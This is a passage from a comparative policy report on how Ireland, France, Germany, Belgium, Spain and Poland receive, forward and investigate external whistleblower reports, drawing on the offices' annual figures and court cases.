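The office forwards reports without checking whether the sender counts as a worker, whether the facts could amount to wrongdoing or whether any evidence supports them. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner says that the Act neither requires nor permits such checks, and that they would duplicate the recipient's work.

The Commissioner's role ends when a recipient accepts the report. It does not supervise the follow-up or hear appeals. Some workers write again to complain that a body ignored their report or investigated it badly, and the Commissioner may decide that the same body is still the right recipient. That body can then close the new report as repetitive if it adds nothing meaningful to the first. The Commissioner also does not decide penalisation claims, which go to the Workplace Relations Commission and the courts, and it cannot impose sanctions.

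The Commissioner reports that many workers believe the Act protects them in advance, when in practice a tribunal or court decides afterwards whether their employer broke the law. Others regard the investigation as theirs and expect a full account of it, but the Act entitles them only to feedback, which can be brief.

Even when the Commissioner accepts a report himself, his powers are narrow. He makes the same initial assessment as any other recipient, asking whether there is initial evidence of wrongdoing, whether the matter is clearly minor and whether the report repeats an earlier one. In one case, a public servant in a dispute with their own department complained that its most senior official had refused to provide them with a representative at the Labour Court. The relevant code of practice says employers should accommodate representation. The Commissioner read this as a duty to let a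 representative attend, but not to find or pay for one, and closed the case.

When he finds evidence of wrongdoing, he generally has to pass the matter to someone who can enforce the law. The process can be slow. One report he accepted in 2023 was still in initial assessment at the start of 2025. He completed the assessment that year and decided to refer some matters to the police and others to the tax authority, but the case was still open at the end of the year. Five related reports from 2024 were still in assessment. Of the 17 reports he accepted in 2025, he closed three within the year and put five on hold because of court proceedings. Most of the others were still in initial assessment when the year ended.

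### Three years of figures

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 283 | 262 | 411 |
| Forwarded, in full or in part | 267 | 249 | 383 |
| Accepted by the Commissioner, in full or in part | 14 | 9 | 17 |

The columns do not add up exactly because the office carries some reports over to the next year and splits others between recipients. Each year, the Commissioner has kept between 3% and 5% of reports and sent the rest elsewhere.

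In 2023 three people sent 36, 35 and 21 reports, almost a third of the total. In 2025 the three most frequent senders sent only 66 between them, although the total had grown by almost half, so repeat senders do not explain the increase. Anonymous reports explain some of it, since they rose from 35 to 76. The office can forward an anonymous report if it is clear, but the recipient often has nobody to question, and the sender receives no feedback.

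The rise may not last. The Department of Justice had received 32 whistleblower complaints by early November 2026, whereas the justice minister passed 60 reports to the Commissioner in 2025. The Irish Times' *Department of Justice receives 32 whistleblower complaints so far this year* (2026) describes the year as heading for a marked reduction. The two counts may not measure exactly the same thing, and they cover only one department, though it was the largest ministerial source in 2025.

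Health and social care produced 104 of the reports made in 2025, about three times as many as education or defence, the next largest sectors. Private-sector reports increased but remained a minority. They are harder to forward, because a private company often has no regulator for general misconduct, and sending the report to the company itself may expose the worker.

The Commissioner counts 20 reports sent to the Central Bank of Ireland in 2025, but the bank's *2025 Report on Protected Disclosures* counts only four from the Commissioner, among 384 disclosures in all. Neither body explains the difference. Successful objections cannot account for all of it, because the gap is 16 and the Commissioner upheld only 14 objections that year across all recipients. The bank may have merged several reports from one sender, or counted some as direct because the sender had also written to the bank, but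 these are guesses. Nobody can therefore use the published figures to follow a report from the Commissioner to the bank.

The bank's figures also show that a forwarding office adds little where a regulator has its own reporting channels. Workers and others sent 380 of the 384 disclosures straight to the bank, which has a phone line, an online form and a dedicated team.

### A regulator whose listing was out of date

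A person who worked in an accommodation centre for asylum seekers anonymously reported concerns about staff behaviour to the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which inspects health and social care services. This was a sensible choice, because HIQA monitors such centres against national standards published in 2019. HIQA nevertheless sent the report to the Commissioner, who sent it back.

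The report went through the Commissioner because the regulations on prescribed persons were out of date. They date from 2020 and list HIQA for the safety and quality of health and social care services. HIQA's duties have since grown to include certain accommodation centres, but the government has not updated the listing. HIQA was therefore the right body to act on the report but not a prescribed person for it. If HIQA had kept the report, someone might later have argued that the worker had not reported in the manner the Act specifies, which could have put the worker's protection at risk. The Commissioner removed that risk by returning the report to HIQA's chief executive as an "other suitable person".

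HIQA has asked several times for an updated listing, which the Commissioner says requires several government departments to coordinate. HIQA sends him more reports than any other prescribed person, 36 in 2025, but he does not say how many went back to HIQA. Any regulator that takes on new duties could face the same delay, including regulators under the AI Act. A state can avoid this by using the same law that gives a regulator new duties to update the list, or by listing each regulator for everything within its legal remit, including duties added later.

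Updating the list would not help everyone in these centres, because most centres are still outside HIQA's inspection remit. The Commissioner calls this unacceptable. He has also drawn attention to other areas where he struggled to find anyone with the power to act, including the internal governance of trade unions and the finances of sports clubs. He had raised home care too, and in December 2025 the government published a bill to register and inspect home care providers. He was not solely responsible for the bill, but his office is well placed to notice such gaps because it has to find a recipient for every report.

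### A report that one body refused

In the second case, Revenue, the Irish tax authority, received an anonymous report of alleged tax offences, fraud and misuse of the CE mark by a company. Manufacturers use the mark to declare that a product meets EU safety requirements. The company was allegedly importing products without the mark and passing them off as marked. Revenue kept the parts it could deal with and sent the CE-mark allegations to the Commissioner.

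He chose the National Standards Authority of Ireland, which is a prescribed person for standards and product certification. The authority objected. Under the 1996 act that governs it, using a standard mark without a licence is an offence, but the authority has no power to investigate or prosecute. Only the enterprise minister and the head of the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission can bring summary proceedings for these offences.

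The Commissioner had 14 days to check the objection and find another recipient. He accepted the objection. The consumer commission is a prescribed person for consumer law, but he could not be certain in the time available that this covered the report. He therefore wrote to the commission, asking it to accept the report as a prescribed person or, failing that, as an "other suitable person". The commission accepted the report.

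By then the allegation about unsafe products had passed through three public bodies and reached a fourth. The Commissioner's first choice was reasonable given the wording of the regulations, which describe the subjects a body deals with but not whether it can enforce the law on them. The standards authority knew at once what the Commissioner's staff would have had to find in a 30-year-old statute, and this is the best argument for letting recipients object. The alternative wording in the final letter also seems worth copying, since it prevented a second argument about which legal category applied.

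### The Commissioner's complaints

Deering's longest-running complaint is about the deadlines, which he calls "unrealistic and unhelpful" and first raised with the government before the Act was passed. The deadlines are counted in calendar days, so 14 days includes at most ten working days, and fewer around public holidays. In 2025 his office acknowledged reports on time but extended the forwarding deadline for 72 of them, more than one in six, partly because of the Christmas period. The law allows no extension for a recipient deciding whether to object, or for the Commissioner deciding on the objection.

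The Commissioner's haste does not seem to cause many wrong decisions. In 2025, recipients objected to 43 reports (the annual report gives 44 in another chapter), or about one in nine of those forwarded. The Commissioner upheld 14 objections and rejected 29, so his first choice of recipient stood for more than 96% of forwarded reports. This figure probably overstates his accuracy a little, because a recipient who needs more than seven days to read a complicated report loses the chance to object.

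His case is strongest for the stages whose deadlines cannot be extended. By the time a recipient objects, the obvious choice of recipient has already failed, and the office may have to learn an unfamiliar area of law in two weeks. A power to extend that two-week period in complex cases, with an explanation to the worker, would affect only a few dozen reports a year. Lengthening the first 14 days for everyone would be harder to justify, since the office can already extend them and every worker would wait longer. The government could decide on these changes in its review of how the framework works in practice, for which it was preparing a public consultation in November 2026 (Loughlin, 2026, *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*).

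Deering also objects to the number of workplace grievances, and to complaints from dissatisfied customers of public bodies. His staff read every report, so they are well placed to notice these. But they do not assess whether a report meets the legal definition, so the office does not know how many fail it. The 56 reports that went to the Workplace Relations Commission are a poor estimate of that number, because the Commission is a proper recipient for some genuine disclosures.

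The complaint about AI-written reports is newer and rests on less evidence, and the office has not published how many it has received. Staff say these reports contain a lot of general material and sometimes cite laws that do not exist, which makes the central allegation harder to find. Extra length does more harm here than in most complaint systems because someone has to read the whole report to know where to send it.

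### Challenges in court

Workers cannot appeal the Commissioner's choice of recipient, but they can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the choice was lawful. The first such challenge concerned a report that the Commissioner had sent to a government department, which closed it as repetitive. On 12 December 2024, the court confirmed that the Commissioner has broad discretion in choosing recipients, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor.

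Three more people sought permission for judicial review in 2025. One argues that the Commissioner should have investigated her report himself. He had sent it to the head of the Department of Defence, although she said it implicated a senior official there. The case concerns the weakest point of the Irish model, which is that the law requires the Commissioner to judge, quickly and mostly on paper, the risk of sending a report to the organisation accused in it.

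In September 2025 Ms Justice Nuala Jackson ruled on a preliminary question in that case, holding that the Commissioner could use the disclosures as evidence in his defence, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* reported. The duty of confidentiality allows disclosure where it is necessary and proportionate, with safeguards such as blacking out names. The ruling is reasonable, since an official could hardly defend his decision without showing the court what he had received. But if a worker or a colleague sues, a redacted version of the worker's report may end up in the court file. The Commissioner expected the main hearing later in 2026.

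The High Court gave two further judgments in 2026: O'Donnell (2026), in *McLoughlin -v- The Protected Disclosures Commissioner and Ors*, on 10 March, and Ferriter (2026), in *Cahill and Anor -v- Office Of Protected Disclosures Commissioner and Ors*, on 21 May. Judging by the dates, these probably concern the other two challenges from 2025. The court's register entries do not give the outcomes. The Irish Courts Intelligence Briefing's *Eighteen Judgments in Seven Days* (2026) lists McLoughlin's application as refused, but the same newsletter gives the number of judgments that week as both eighteen and zero, so it is not reliable enough to confirm the outcome. Both judgments are worth reading before relying on the Commissioner's broad discretion.

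### The case for forwarding without screening

The office receives many grievances and forwards them all. Screening them first would save recipients time. The Irish Times reports that government departments have spent thousands on outside analysis of whistleblowers' claims. Screening would also spare some people a long wait. Someone who falls outside the legal definition of a worker may now wait five weeks for a recipient, then learn that they can't use the procedure, which the Commissioner's staff could have spotted on the first day.

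But a screening office would have to judge, within two weeks and without specialist knowledge, whether an allegation about medicine, banking or product safety had any substance. Wrongly rejecting a true report would be worse than forwarding a grievance that wastes some hours of a regulator's time, because the danger would continue and the worker might conclude that nobody is interested. Legal status is also a poor guide to whether information is useful, since someone who is not a worker under the Act may still be right about an unsafe product. The Commissioner praises recipients that close the formal procedure but use the information in their inspections, which they can do only if they receive it.

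A more limited check would address part of the complaint. When ministers' offices forward letters that may not be reports, the Commissioner's staff sometimes ask the writer what they intended. They could ask the same of anyone whose report looks like a personal dispute, and explain where such disputes normally go. The worker would still decide whether to pursue the report, and the staff would not have to judge the allegation.

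The lack of any record of results is harder to defend. The office forwarded about 900 reports in three years, but its role ends when a recipient accepts a report, so it cannot tell how many led to an inspection, a prosecution or no action. Individual recipients publish some figures. The Central Bank had 296 allegations under investigation in 2025, and 41 of the investigations contributed to outcomes such as closer supervision, public warnings or enforcement. If every recipient had to send the Commissioner a short notice when it closed a forwarded report, he could see which bodies never act on the reports he sends and consider that when choosing future recipients, without needing any power to overrule them.

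## Sorting reports among many regulators: France's external authorities

France published a list of recipients and left the choice to the whistleblower, whereas an Irish worker who does not know where to send a report can have the Commissioner find the right recipient. In France, the Défenseur des droits steps in when no recipient on the list fits the report or when the report reaches the wrong body.

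Until 2022, French whistleblowers normally had to report to their employer first and could approach a public authority only if the employer did not act within a reasonable time. Parliament removed this requirement in March 2022 to comply with the Directive. In October, the Ministère de la Justice's *Décret no 2022-1284 du 3 octobre 2022* (2022) named 41 authorities that must accept reports directly. Officials call them external authorities, or AERS from the French initials.

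### What the list covers

The decree lists the authorities under 23 subject headings. The first 12 follow the Directive, from public procurement to the internal market. The others add national subjects such as defence, education, working conditions and culture, but none mentions artificial intelligence. The Défenseur is itself the listed authority for four subjects: the rights of people dealing with public services, children's rights, discrimination, and the professional conduct of security personnel, such as police officers.

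The 41 bodies have little in common. They include independent regulators such as the financial markets authority, ministry departments such as the tax and customs directorates, several inspectorates, and the national councils of nine professions, from doctors to architects.

The headings are often narrower than the work these bodies do. The tax directorate, for example, is listed for VAT fraud and corporate tax fraud but not for income tax fraud. According to the Défenseur des droits, any report to a listed authority is a valid external report, and the authority must deal with it if the matter falls within its ordinary powers. On that reading, a bookkeeper can validly report an executive's undeclared income to the tax directorate. The heading determines only whether the authority has to follow the decree's special procedure.

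This reading spares whistleblowers the kind of doubt that arose in Ireland when HIQA's listing fell out of date. But a clearer decree would be safer, because the reading is not a court ruling and the Défenseur des droits' decisions are not binding, as its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains.

### The route of a misdirected report

In 2022 and 2023, the Défenseur received more than 90 requests from people asking where to report. It names an authority and lets them decide whether to approach it.

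A listed authority that receives a report directly first checks whether the matter falls within its competence and whether the report meets the legal definition. The Irish Commissioner leaves the second check to the recipient. If the French authority lacks competence or shares competence with another body, Article 10 of the decree requires it to send the report "without delay" to the competent external authority or to the Défenseur, and to tell the whistleblower. The decree sets no deadline in days.

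Suppose a nurse reports dangerous practices in a private clinic to the Haute Autorité de santé, the national body for quality in health care, because it is listed under public health. The Haute Autorité has no power to investigate. The regional health agency can inspect the clinic but is not on the list, so the Haute Autorité sends the report to the Défenseur. The Défenseur informs the nurse and forwards the report to the regional agency in a double envelope, with a reminder that the agency must keep her identity confidential. Only then can an inspector examine the allegation. In 2025 the Haute Autorité had to forward nearly every report it received without examining it.

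The detour follows from Article 10, under which a listed authority can send a report it cannot handle only to another "external authority" or to the Défenseur des droits. "External authority" means a body on the list, so on a strict reading only the Défenseur may send the report to an unlisted body. The Défenseur favours a looser reading, in which contacting an unlisted body is one way of handling a report. This reading is reasonably convincing when the listed authority has some competence of its own, because the decree allows it to use the means at its disposal and to share information with third parties where handling the report requires it. It is less convincing when the authority has no competence, since the decree then requires it to transmit the report rather than handle it.

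Listed authorities often know exactly who should receive a report. The labour directorate works with the labour inspectorate, and the national medical council works with its departmental councils, but neither the inspectorate nor the departmental councils are on the list. In such cases the Défenseur does only what the listed authority could have done itself, and the whistleblower has to wait longer. Authorities asked the Défenseur to redirect three reports in 2023 and 15 in the first three months of 2024, and this extra step has become more of a burden as volumes have grown.

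The Défenseur wants the government and Parliament to amend the decree and the 2016 whistleblowing law so that a listed authority can send a report directly to any authority able to deal with it, with a reminder about confidentiality. The Défenseur would keep only the cases where nobody can identify the right body, or where that body may not be able to handle the report as the law requires.

The case for this reform is strong, but it would leave a gap in the national figures. Unlisted bodies and prosecutors do not send the Défenseur statistics on whistleblowing, so the reports that reach them are missing from those figures. Direct transfers would be faster, but would probably leave more reports out unless the sender had to record where each one went.

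### What the national figures count

Each listed authority must send the Défenseur an annual report on its work. Thirty-eight did so for 2024, declaring 4,629 requests in total, and 33 did so for 2025, declaring 10,505.

These figures count requests rather than whistleblowers, and authorities differ in which requests they include. Some count every request that falls within their whistleblowing remit, while others count every request from a person who claims to be a whistleblower or might be one. Authorities also use the word *alerte* differently. It should mean a report that meets the legal definition, but an authority with no other public channel may apply it to everything it receives.

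The totals also depend on which authorities are included:

| Authorities counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that sent in a report | not given | 4,629 | 10,505 |
| The 25 that receive more than 25 requests a year | not given | 4,709 | 10,558 |
| The ten that already did so in 2023 | 1,349 | 3,287 | 7,460 |

The first and second rows cannot both be right, because 25 authorities cannot receive more requests than the whole group they belong to. The differences are small, 80 requests in one year and 53 in the other, but the Défenseur does not explain them. The Whistleblowing Monitor's *New Report on France's Whistleblowing Protection in 2024-2025* gives a total of 2,000 for 2023. That looks high, since the 24 other authorities that reported figures for that year received fewer than 25 requests each, and 11 of them received none. All the figures nevertheless show that requests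 more than doubled in 2025.

The 25 busier authorities handled 40% of their requests under the whistleblowing procedure in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The remaining 60% or so included genuine reports sent to the wrong authority. The figures also reflect different practices, as some authorities sort requests before applying the procedure and others put everything through it.

Inquiries grew far more slowly than requests. The authorities opened 1,198 in 2024 and 1,228 in 2025, so the number of inquiries per 100 requests fell from about 26 to 12. They referred 25 cases to prosecutors in 2024 and 53 in 2025.

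Most of the additional requests may have contained nothing to investigate. The authorities may also have lacked the capacity for more inquiries, since their resources have hardly changed. The figures are not enough to determine which explanation matters more. They are also incomplete, because the Défenseur's averages of 37 inquiries per authority for 2024 and 45 for 2025 imply that about 32 authorities supplied this figure for 2024 but only about 27 for 2025. What counts as an "inquiry" can also differ between authorities.

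### The anti-corruption agency's 2,257 reports

The Agence française anticorruption (AFA), the national anti-corruption agency, received 2,257 reports in 2025, 180% more than in 2024. This rise accounts for about a quarter of the national increase. According to the agency's director, Isabelle Jégouzo, only 11% of the reports were usable or within its remit. Staff therefore had to read some 2,000 other reports to find about 250 of these.

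The agency sent 18 reports to prosecutors, about a third of all such referrals by external authorities that year. It passed another 50 to bodies that could order an audit, an internal inquiry or disciplinary action. It also keeps some reports that contain too little information to pursue and uses them to decide which organisations to inspect. For example, several vague reports of rigged contracts involving the same supplier may justify an inspection, even though one alone would prove little.

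Other authorities receive unsuitable reports for different reasons. Savers write to the financial markets authority about investments they regret or suspect to be scams. Patients complain to the medical council about a doctor's manner, and employees bring personal disputes to the labour directorate. These people may have good cause to complain, but French law does not treat someone who reports only their own situation as a whistleblower.

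Better information before people write can reduce the problem. The financial markets authority rewrote its whistleblowing page in November 2021, after finding that more than half of several hundred reports were questions from the public. Such questions in its whistleblowing channels then fell by 43%. The AFA is now building an online form that shows people what to include. More than eight in ten people who contact the external authorities already do so by online form or email, so a few well-chosen questions on a form would reach most of them.

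A form cannot do all the sorting, however. People who have just discovered a fraud may not know which facts matter legally, and a strict form could turn them away before anyone reads their account. The competition and consumer directorate reads the reports that arrive through its whistleblowing channel, then redirects ordinary consumer matters to SignalConso, its large public complaints platform. It says the people concerned do not object. It keeps the whistleblowing procedure for those who need special protection.

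### Listed bodies that receive little or cannot act

Sixteen of the 41 authorities receive almost no reports, and those of the sixteen that submit figures average about five a year. The clearest example is the committee that compensates victims of French nuclear tests. By law it examines only compensation claims, yet the decree lists it as a recipient of reports about public health. The decree also lists the national blood service, which runs a service rather than supervising one. A hospital worker would have little reason to think of reporting to either body.

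A lack of reports and a lack of powers are separate problems. The Haute Autorité de santé and the food and environmental safety agency each receive more than 25 requests a year, but neither can inspect anyone. This is arguably worse than listing an authority that receives few or no reports, because whistleblowers use these channels and lose time.

The professional councils can start disciplinary proceedings but cannot investigate, so they can do little with a serious report that names no particular practitioner. In most of them, elected members must vote before a case goes to the disciplinary chamber, so more people see the report. The veterinary council, whose profession has about 22,000 members, says it sometimes cannot hide who reported an employer. It warns whistleblowers of this and asks whether they want to continue, and so far all of them have accepted the risk.

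The government caused some of these problems when it drew up the list. It consulted the ministries concerned but not every body it intended to name, and it left out bodies with clearly relevant powers. The Défenseur regards the regional health agencies as the most urgent addition, because they inspect hospitals and care homes. The medicines agency has asked to join the list. A law of June 2025 allows whistleblowers to report to Tracfin, the financial intelligence unit, but the government had not yet added Tracfin to the decree when the Défenseur reported in 2026. Whistleblowers also regularly report disputes over civil service law and the auditing of accounts, which no listed authority covers.

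Removing every authority that receives few reports would be a mistake, though. An authority may receive few because it has no useful role, or only because nobody in its sector has heard of the channel. Its powers are a better test. An authority should be on the list if it can establish what happened and make someone correct it, or if it can at least pass the report quickly and lawfully to a body that can.

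### What specialist authorities can do with a good report

The strongest argument for having many recipients is that specialist regulators understand the reports they receive. The nuclear safety authority says that reports have revealed wrongly manufactured or repaired equipment that an inspector would not have found without a specific, detailed examination. Its inspectors also discuss with whistleblowers how suspicion might fall on them. They look for a way to detect the fault during an inspection without revealing that someone reported it, which an office that only forwards reports could not do.

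In another case, an employee told the national nursing council, a listed authority, that a nurse had violated a vulnerable person's dignity, and supplied recordings. The regional health agency, which is not listed, suspended the nurse, and the council later struck her off. The case again shows why listed and unlisted authorities need to be able to contact each other.

Professional secrecy prevents the financial markets authority and the banking supervisor from describing their investigations, even though the decree requires them to give feedback. They now explain the possible steps when they receive a report. Later they may say that they are closing the file or making further checks, but not whether they have opened an investigation. The whistleblower learns the outcome only if the authority publishes a decision. This is a reasonable compromise between two legal duties, but a bank employee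 may find it hard to tell whether the authority is ignoring the report.

### One platform for all the authorities?

Several external authorities have proposed a single point of entry. In one version, a new national body would receive all reports. In a lighter version, the authorities would share an online platform and each would still handle its own cases.

Whistleblowers would no longer need to choose among 41 authorities, or know that a decree lists VAT fraud and income tax fraud differently. The authorities could share the cost of security and collect comparable statistics.

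The Défenseur des droits calls the idea premature. It wants the government to correct the decree first and then see how much of the problem remains, because a shared system could be complicated to build. It also refuses to run a common intake itself, fearing that the extra volume would crowd out the help it gives to whistleblowers. Taking in all the authorities' requests in 2025 would have added more than ten times the number of complaints it already received from whistleblowers. Its 262 staff do all the institution's work, which included 165,011 complaints and requests for information that year.

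That refusal is convincing. If the AFA's experience is any guide, a central office would spend most of its time reading messages that lead nowhere. Ireland's Commissioner struggles to meet its deadlines with 411 reports a year, about 4% of the French volume. A central office would also hold thousands of whistleblowers' names, so a single leak could do great harm.

The argument for delay is weaker, at least against the lighter version. A platform would not give the Haute Autorité de santé any power to inspect, and it would misdirect people if it relied on a bad list. But the government could test a shared form in one sector while it revises the decree. The Défenseur des droits pointed to a suitable place in its first biennial report, in 2024. The labour directorate, the employment and training directorate and the social affairs inspectorate had each set up their own channel, and people were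 already confusing the first two. The Défenseur observed that a common form and procedure would have been clearer for the public and cheaper for all three.

### Waiting for a revised decree

In its 2024 report, the Défenseur asked the government for the first time to review the list. In March 2026 the justice ministry promised in a letter to change the list and the scope of the decree. The government can make both changes without Parliament. The Défenseur also wants Parliament to amend the 2016 law to allow direct transfers to unlisted bodies, but its account of the letter does not mention such transfers.

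No amending decree appears to have followed by early December 2026. Anyone preparing a report should check the current text on Légifrance, the official French legislation website, because a change to the list could add a better recipient or remove the one they had in mind.

The Défenseur's position could also change under its new head. François-Noël Buffet succeeded Claire Hédon on 23 July 2026, according to *Comment mieux protéger les mineurs victimes de traite des êtres humains ?* (2026), an article on a website for French associations. Hédon signed both biennial reports, so the request for direct transfers and the refusal to run a common platform date from her term. Buffet has a six-year term, long enough for him to see whether the ministry keeps its promise.

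## Investigating reports in a central office: Germany, Belgium, Spain and Poland

Germany, Belgium, Spain and Poland each gave one office a duty to receive reports on any subject. Unlike Ireland's Commissioner, these offices first decide whether the law covers a report. Some also weigh the evidence, question employers or investigate. How far they go depends on their powers and staff numbers.

### Germany

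Germany's external reporting office opened on 2 July 2023, the day the Whistleblower Protection Act took effect. Workers could already go to the police, prosecutors or regulators, but lawmakers wanted to spare them the search for the right authority, according to *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes* (Kölbel, 2025), a study based on the office's records and interviews with its staff. The Act does not protect people who go straight to the police or a regulator. They depend on older case law, which normally requires them to have tried to solve the problem internally first.

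The office is a unit of the Federal Office of Justice, but by law it works independently of that agency's other tasks. Since April 2025 the agency has also been responsible for punishing breaches of the Act, such as retaliation, within the Justice Ministry's remit, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Federal Office of Justice assumes responsibility for administrative offences*. Because the same agency now holds whistleblowers' confidential files and fines employers, the internal separation matters more than it did at first.

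The office accepts reports about any crime, certain breaches of worker-protection rules and breaches of many EU rules. It does not cover financial markets or competition law, because the financial regulator BaFin runs an external channel for the first and the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, runs one for the second.

After staff acknowledge a report, a case officer checks whether the sender learned the facts through work, whether the Act covers the breach, and whether the report contains enough to investigate. When giving feedback, the officer usually agrees with the whistleblower on what to send to which authority. The first version sent normally leaves out anything that could identify people. If the receiving authority has questions, the office relays them to the whistleblower and helps with the answers.

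According to its annual report to parliament, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), Germany's externe Meldestelle des Bundes keeps a forwarded file open until the other authority has finished its investigation, no further step is possible, and the whistleblower knows as much of the result as secrecy rules allow. Ireland's Commissioner has no such continuing role.

The office can also demand information from the employer, the people concerned, third parties and other authorities when it needs this to check a report, under Section 29 of the Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, 2023). Kölbel found that case officers only occasionally do their own research and request information even more rarely. Direct contact with employers has helped mainly where a company or public body had failed to set up a proper internal channel.

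In 2024 the office received 1,802 reports and 814 requests for advice. It passed 71 cases to prosecutors and 143 to other authorities, such as those for workplace safety, tax and the environment. Another 23 cases led to internal inquiries at the employer. These 237 outcomes account for at most 13% of the year's reports. Prosecutors told the office that they had opened investigations in 33 cases. The annual report does not give the number of confirmed breaches, though it mentions inspectors who visited sites and stopped fire safety and food hygiene problems.

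Kölbel's study found that about a fifth of the 2,212 reports received by the end of 2024 had no connection with work. People wrote about their neighbours or something they had seen online. Staff first classed 570 reports as involving possible crimes but had sent only 108 to prosecutors by spring 2025. They had not yet dealt with some of the rest. Others contained too little information, fell outside the Act, or could not be pursued without exposing the whistleblower.

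Anonymity makes that last problem worse. More than 58% of the reports were anonymous, and the share rose from 40% in the second half of 2023 to 71% a year later. Since July 2024, staff have been able to exchange messages with anonymous senders through an online platform, but some senders never log in again. Staff then cannot ask which details would identify the sender, so they often cannot forward the report.

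At the start of 2025, the office had 11 full-time posts, fewer than lawmakers had planned, and seven case officers. The case officers skim each new report within days but often don't examine it properly until the three-month deadline approaches. More than 1,400 further reports arrived in the first half of 2025.

### Belgium

Belgium gave its Federal Ombudsman two roles, under two laws passed in late 2022. The Ombudsman's Integrity Centre investigates reports about federal public bodies and can make recommendations. When a report concerns a company, the Centre checks whether it is admissible and forwards it to the authority in charge of investigating, according to a brochure by the Federal Ombudsman. This second role requires arrangements with each authority. For example, the Belgian Audit Oversight Board's *Cooperation with the federal Ombudsman* describes a November 2024 agreement under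 which the Board and the Ombudsman send each other reports.

The division is sensible because an ombudsman already knows how ministries work and is used to asking them for explanations, whereas checking a company's accounts or machinery requires an inspectorate.

However, very few reports get as far as an investigation. The Ombudsman (Médiateur fédéral, 2026) opened 826 whistleblower files in 2025, made up of 766 reports and 60 protection cases. It counted 613 reports about the private sector and 89 about federal bodies, and found 16.5% and 11.5% of them admissible, or roughly 100 and 10 reports. These counts leave 64 of the 766 reports unexplained. A graphic in the Dutch version of the announcement, *Persbericht Jaarverslag 2025* (federale Ombudsman, 2026), instead gives 645 and 121 files, which add up to 766.

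More than half of the inadmissible cases concerned facts that had not arisen in a work setting. The law itself causes some of the other refusals. "Social fraud" accounted for 347 of the 613 private-sector reports, but the law does not define the term, and the authorities handling these reports interpret it differently. The two laws also set different conditions, procedures and time limits. Belgium's Federal Institute for Human Rights considers the system hard to understand, even for the authorities that apply it, according to the Belga News Agency's *Whistleblower protection remains too complex, Federal Institute for Human Rights warns*. In December 2025 the Ombudsman sent ministers its own proposals for simpler rules.

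Anonymous reports also tend to fail in Belgium, where they make up 44% of private-sector reports. The Ombudsman rejects most of them because it has too little information to support the file. Since mid-2025, the Ombudsman has had a tool for communicating with anonymous senders, a year after Germany introduced one.

### Spain

Spain's Law 2/2023 provided for a new body, the Independent Authority for the Protection of Informants. The government approved its statute in October 2024, and it began work on 1 September 2025. The statute, published in the official gazette BOE (2024), authorises it to run the external reporting channel, advise the government and impose penalties.

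An organisation that commits a very serious infringement can be fined up to €1 million. The fines are for breaches of the whistleblower law, such as retaliation or revealing someone's identity, and not for the fraud or pollution that the whistleblower reported. If the authority investigates misconduct by an official, it can only recommend disciplinary action. Its president, Manuel Villoria, told parliament in May 2026 that organisations should have to justify ignoring such a recommendation. Otherwise, he warned, many investigations would have no effect and people would stop reporting.

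The record of that hearing (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) contains the authority's first results. The authority received 174 reports in its first four months, almost a third of them anonymous. It handled 71% itself and passed 29% to regional authorities. By the end of December it had closed 167 and was still investigating seven. On average, it acknowledged reports after 1.1 days and closed files after 27.3 days, although the law allows three months. It began enquiries into possible retaliation or breaches of the whistleblower law in five cases but opened no formal penalty proceedings in 2025.

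Villoria called the number of closed files an extraordinary success for so small a staff. Fernando de Rosa of the opposition People's Party objected that 60% of cases fail at the admission stage, by the authority's own figures. His objection is sound. If most closures are refusals or transfers, a short average time is weak evidence of the ability to investigate, and nobody can complete many serious fraud inquiries in 27 days.

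The staffing figures support him. The authority has 18 posts. It had filled eight by the end of 2025 and 14 by the time of the hearing. Only three people worked in the department for protection and investigation, and more than 600 reports had arrived by then. Villoria himself said this was not viable.

The division of cases between national and regional authorities creates another obstacle. The national authority covers state bodies and private-sector breaches that affect more than one region. Regional authorities cover regional and local government, as well as private-sector breaches within a single region. Seven regions and the cities of Ceuta and Melilla had no authority of their own in May 2026. The national authority cannot take over their cases unless they sign an agreement and pay for the service, so it has to reject most reports from those places. A worker at a local company there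 may have no external channel. The European Commission has received complaints about this.

### Poland

Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, usually called the Ombudsman, has received external reports since 25 December 2024 under the Act of 14 June 2024. The office checks whether a report comes from a work context and concerns a field listed in the Act, then forwards it to the competent public body. It follows up on a report itself only if the report concerns constitutional rights and freedoms and no other body is competent.

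People can also report directly to any competent public body. A body that receives a report outside its field must normally pass it on within 14 days, or 30 in justified cases, according to the company NTT's guide to the procedure, *Zgłaszanie naruszeń za pośrednictwem zewnętrznych kanałów* (2025).

*Sprawozdanie dotyczące zgłoszeń zewnętrznych sygnalistów za rok 2024 i 2025* (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2026) is the Polish Ombudsman's first report on the whistleblowing system and covers the period to the end of 2025. The office received 690 matters through its reporting channels and accepted 222, or 32%, as whistleblower reports. It kept 14 for its own follow-up and forwarded others, most often to the tax administration (48), the data protection office (29) and the National Prosecutor's Office (24).

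The same document contains a national count of what investigators found, which the other three countries lack. Polish public bodies declared 1,908 reports and 1,006 inquiries. They confirmed a breach of the law in 180 cases and found none in 467, so they upheld the allegation in about 28% of the cases they decided. The breaches caused about 15 million złoty in damage, of which the state had recovered less than 1%.

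These figures are rough. Some bodies count every message that arrives through a whistleblowing channel, while others count only reports that meet the legal definition. When one body forwards a report to another, both may count it, or neither. Open and finished inquiries add up to more than the total.

The definition of "public body" is a more basic problem. It is so unclear that 5,285 institutions, including schools, libraries and opera houses, sent the Ombudsman a return, although only 339 had received a report. Many asked the Ombudsman whether the law applied to them. The office could not issue guidelines because it considers doing so incompatible with its constitutional independence. Public bodies also pass reports back and forth because they cannot tell which of them should act, and each transfer lets more people see a confidential report. A central recipient can prevent this only if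 it has the authority to decide which body is competent, as Ireland's Commissioner does.

### Comparing the results

The table uses the offices' own figures. A dash means that those figures include no such number.

| | Germany, 2024 | Belgium, 2025 | Spain, Sept.–Dec. 2025 | Poland, Dec. 2024–Dec. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,802 | 766 | 174 | 690 |
| Within remit | – | about 110 | about 40% | 222 |
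| Passed on | 214 | – | about 50 | 101 to the three main recipients |
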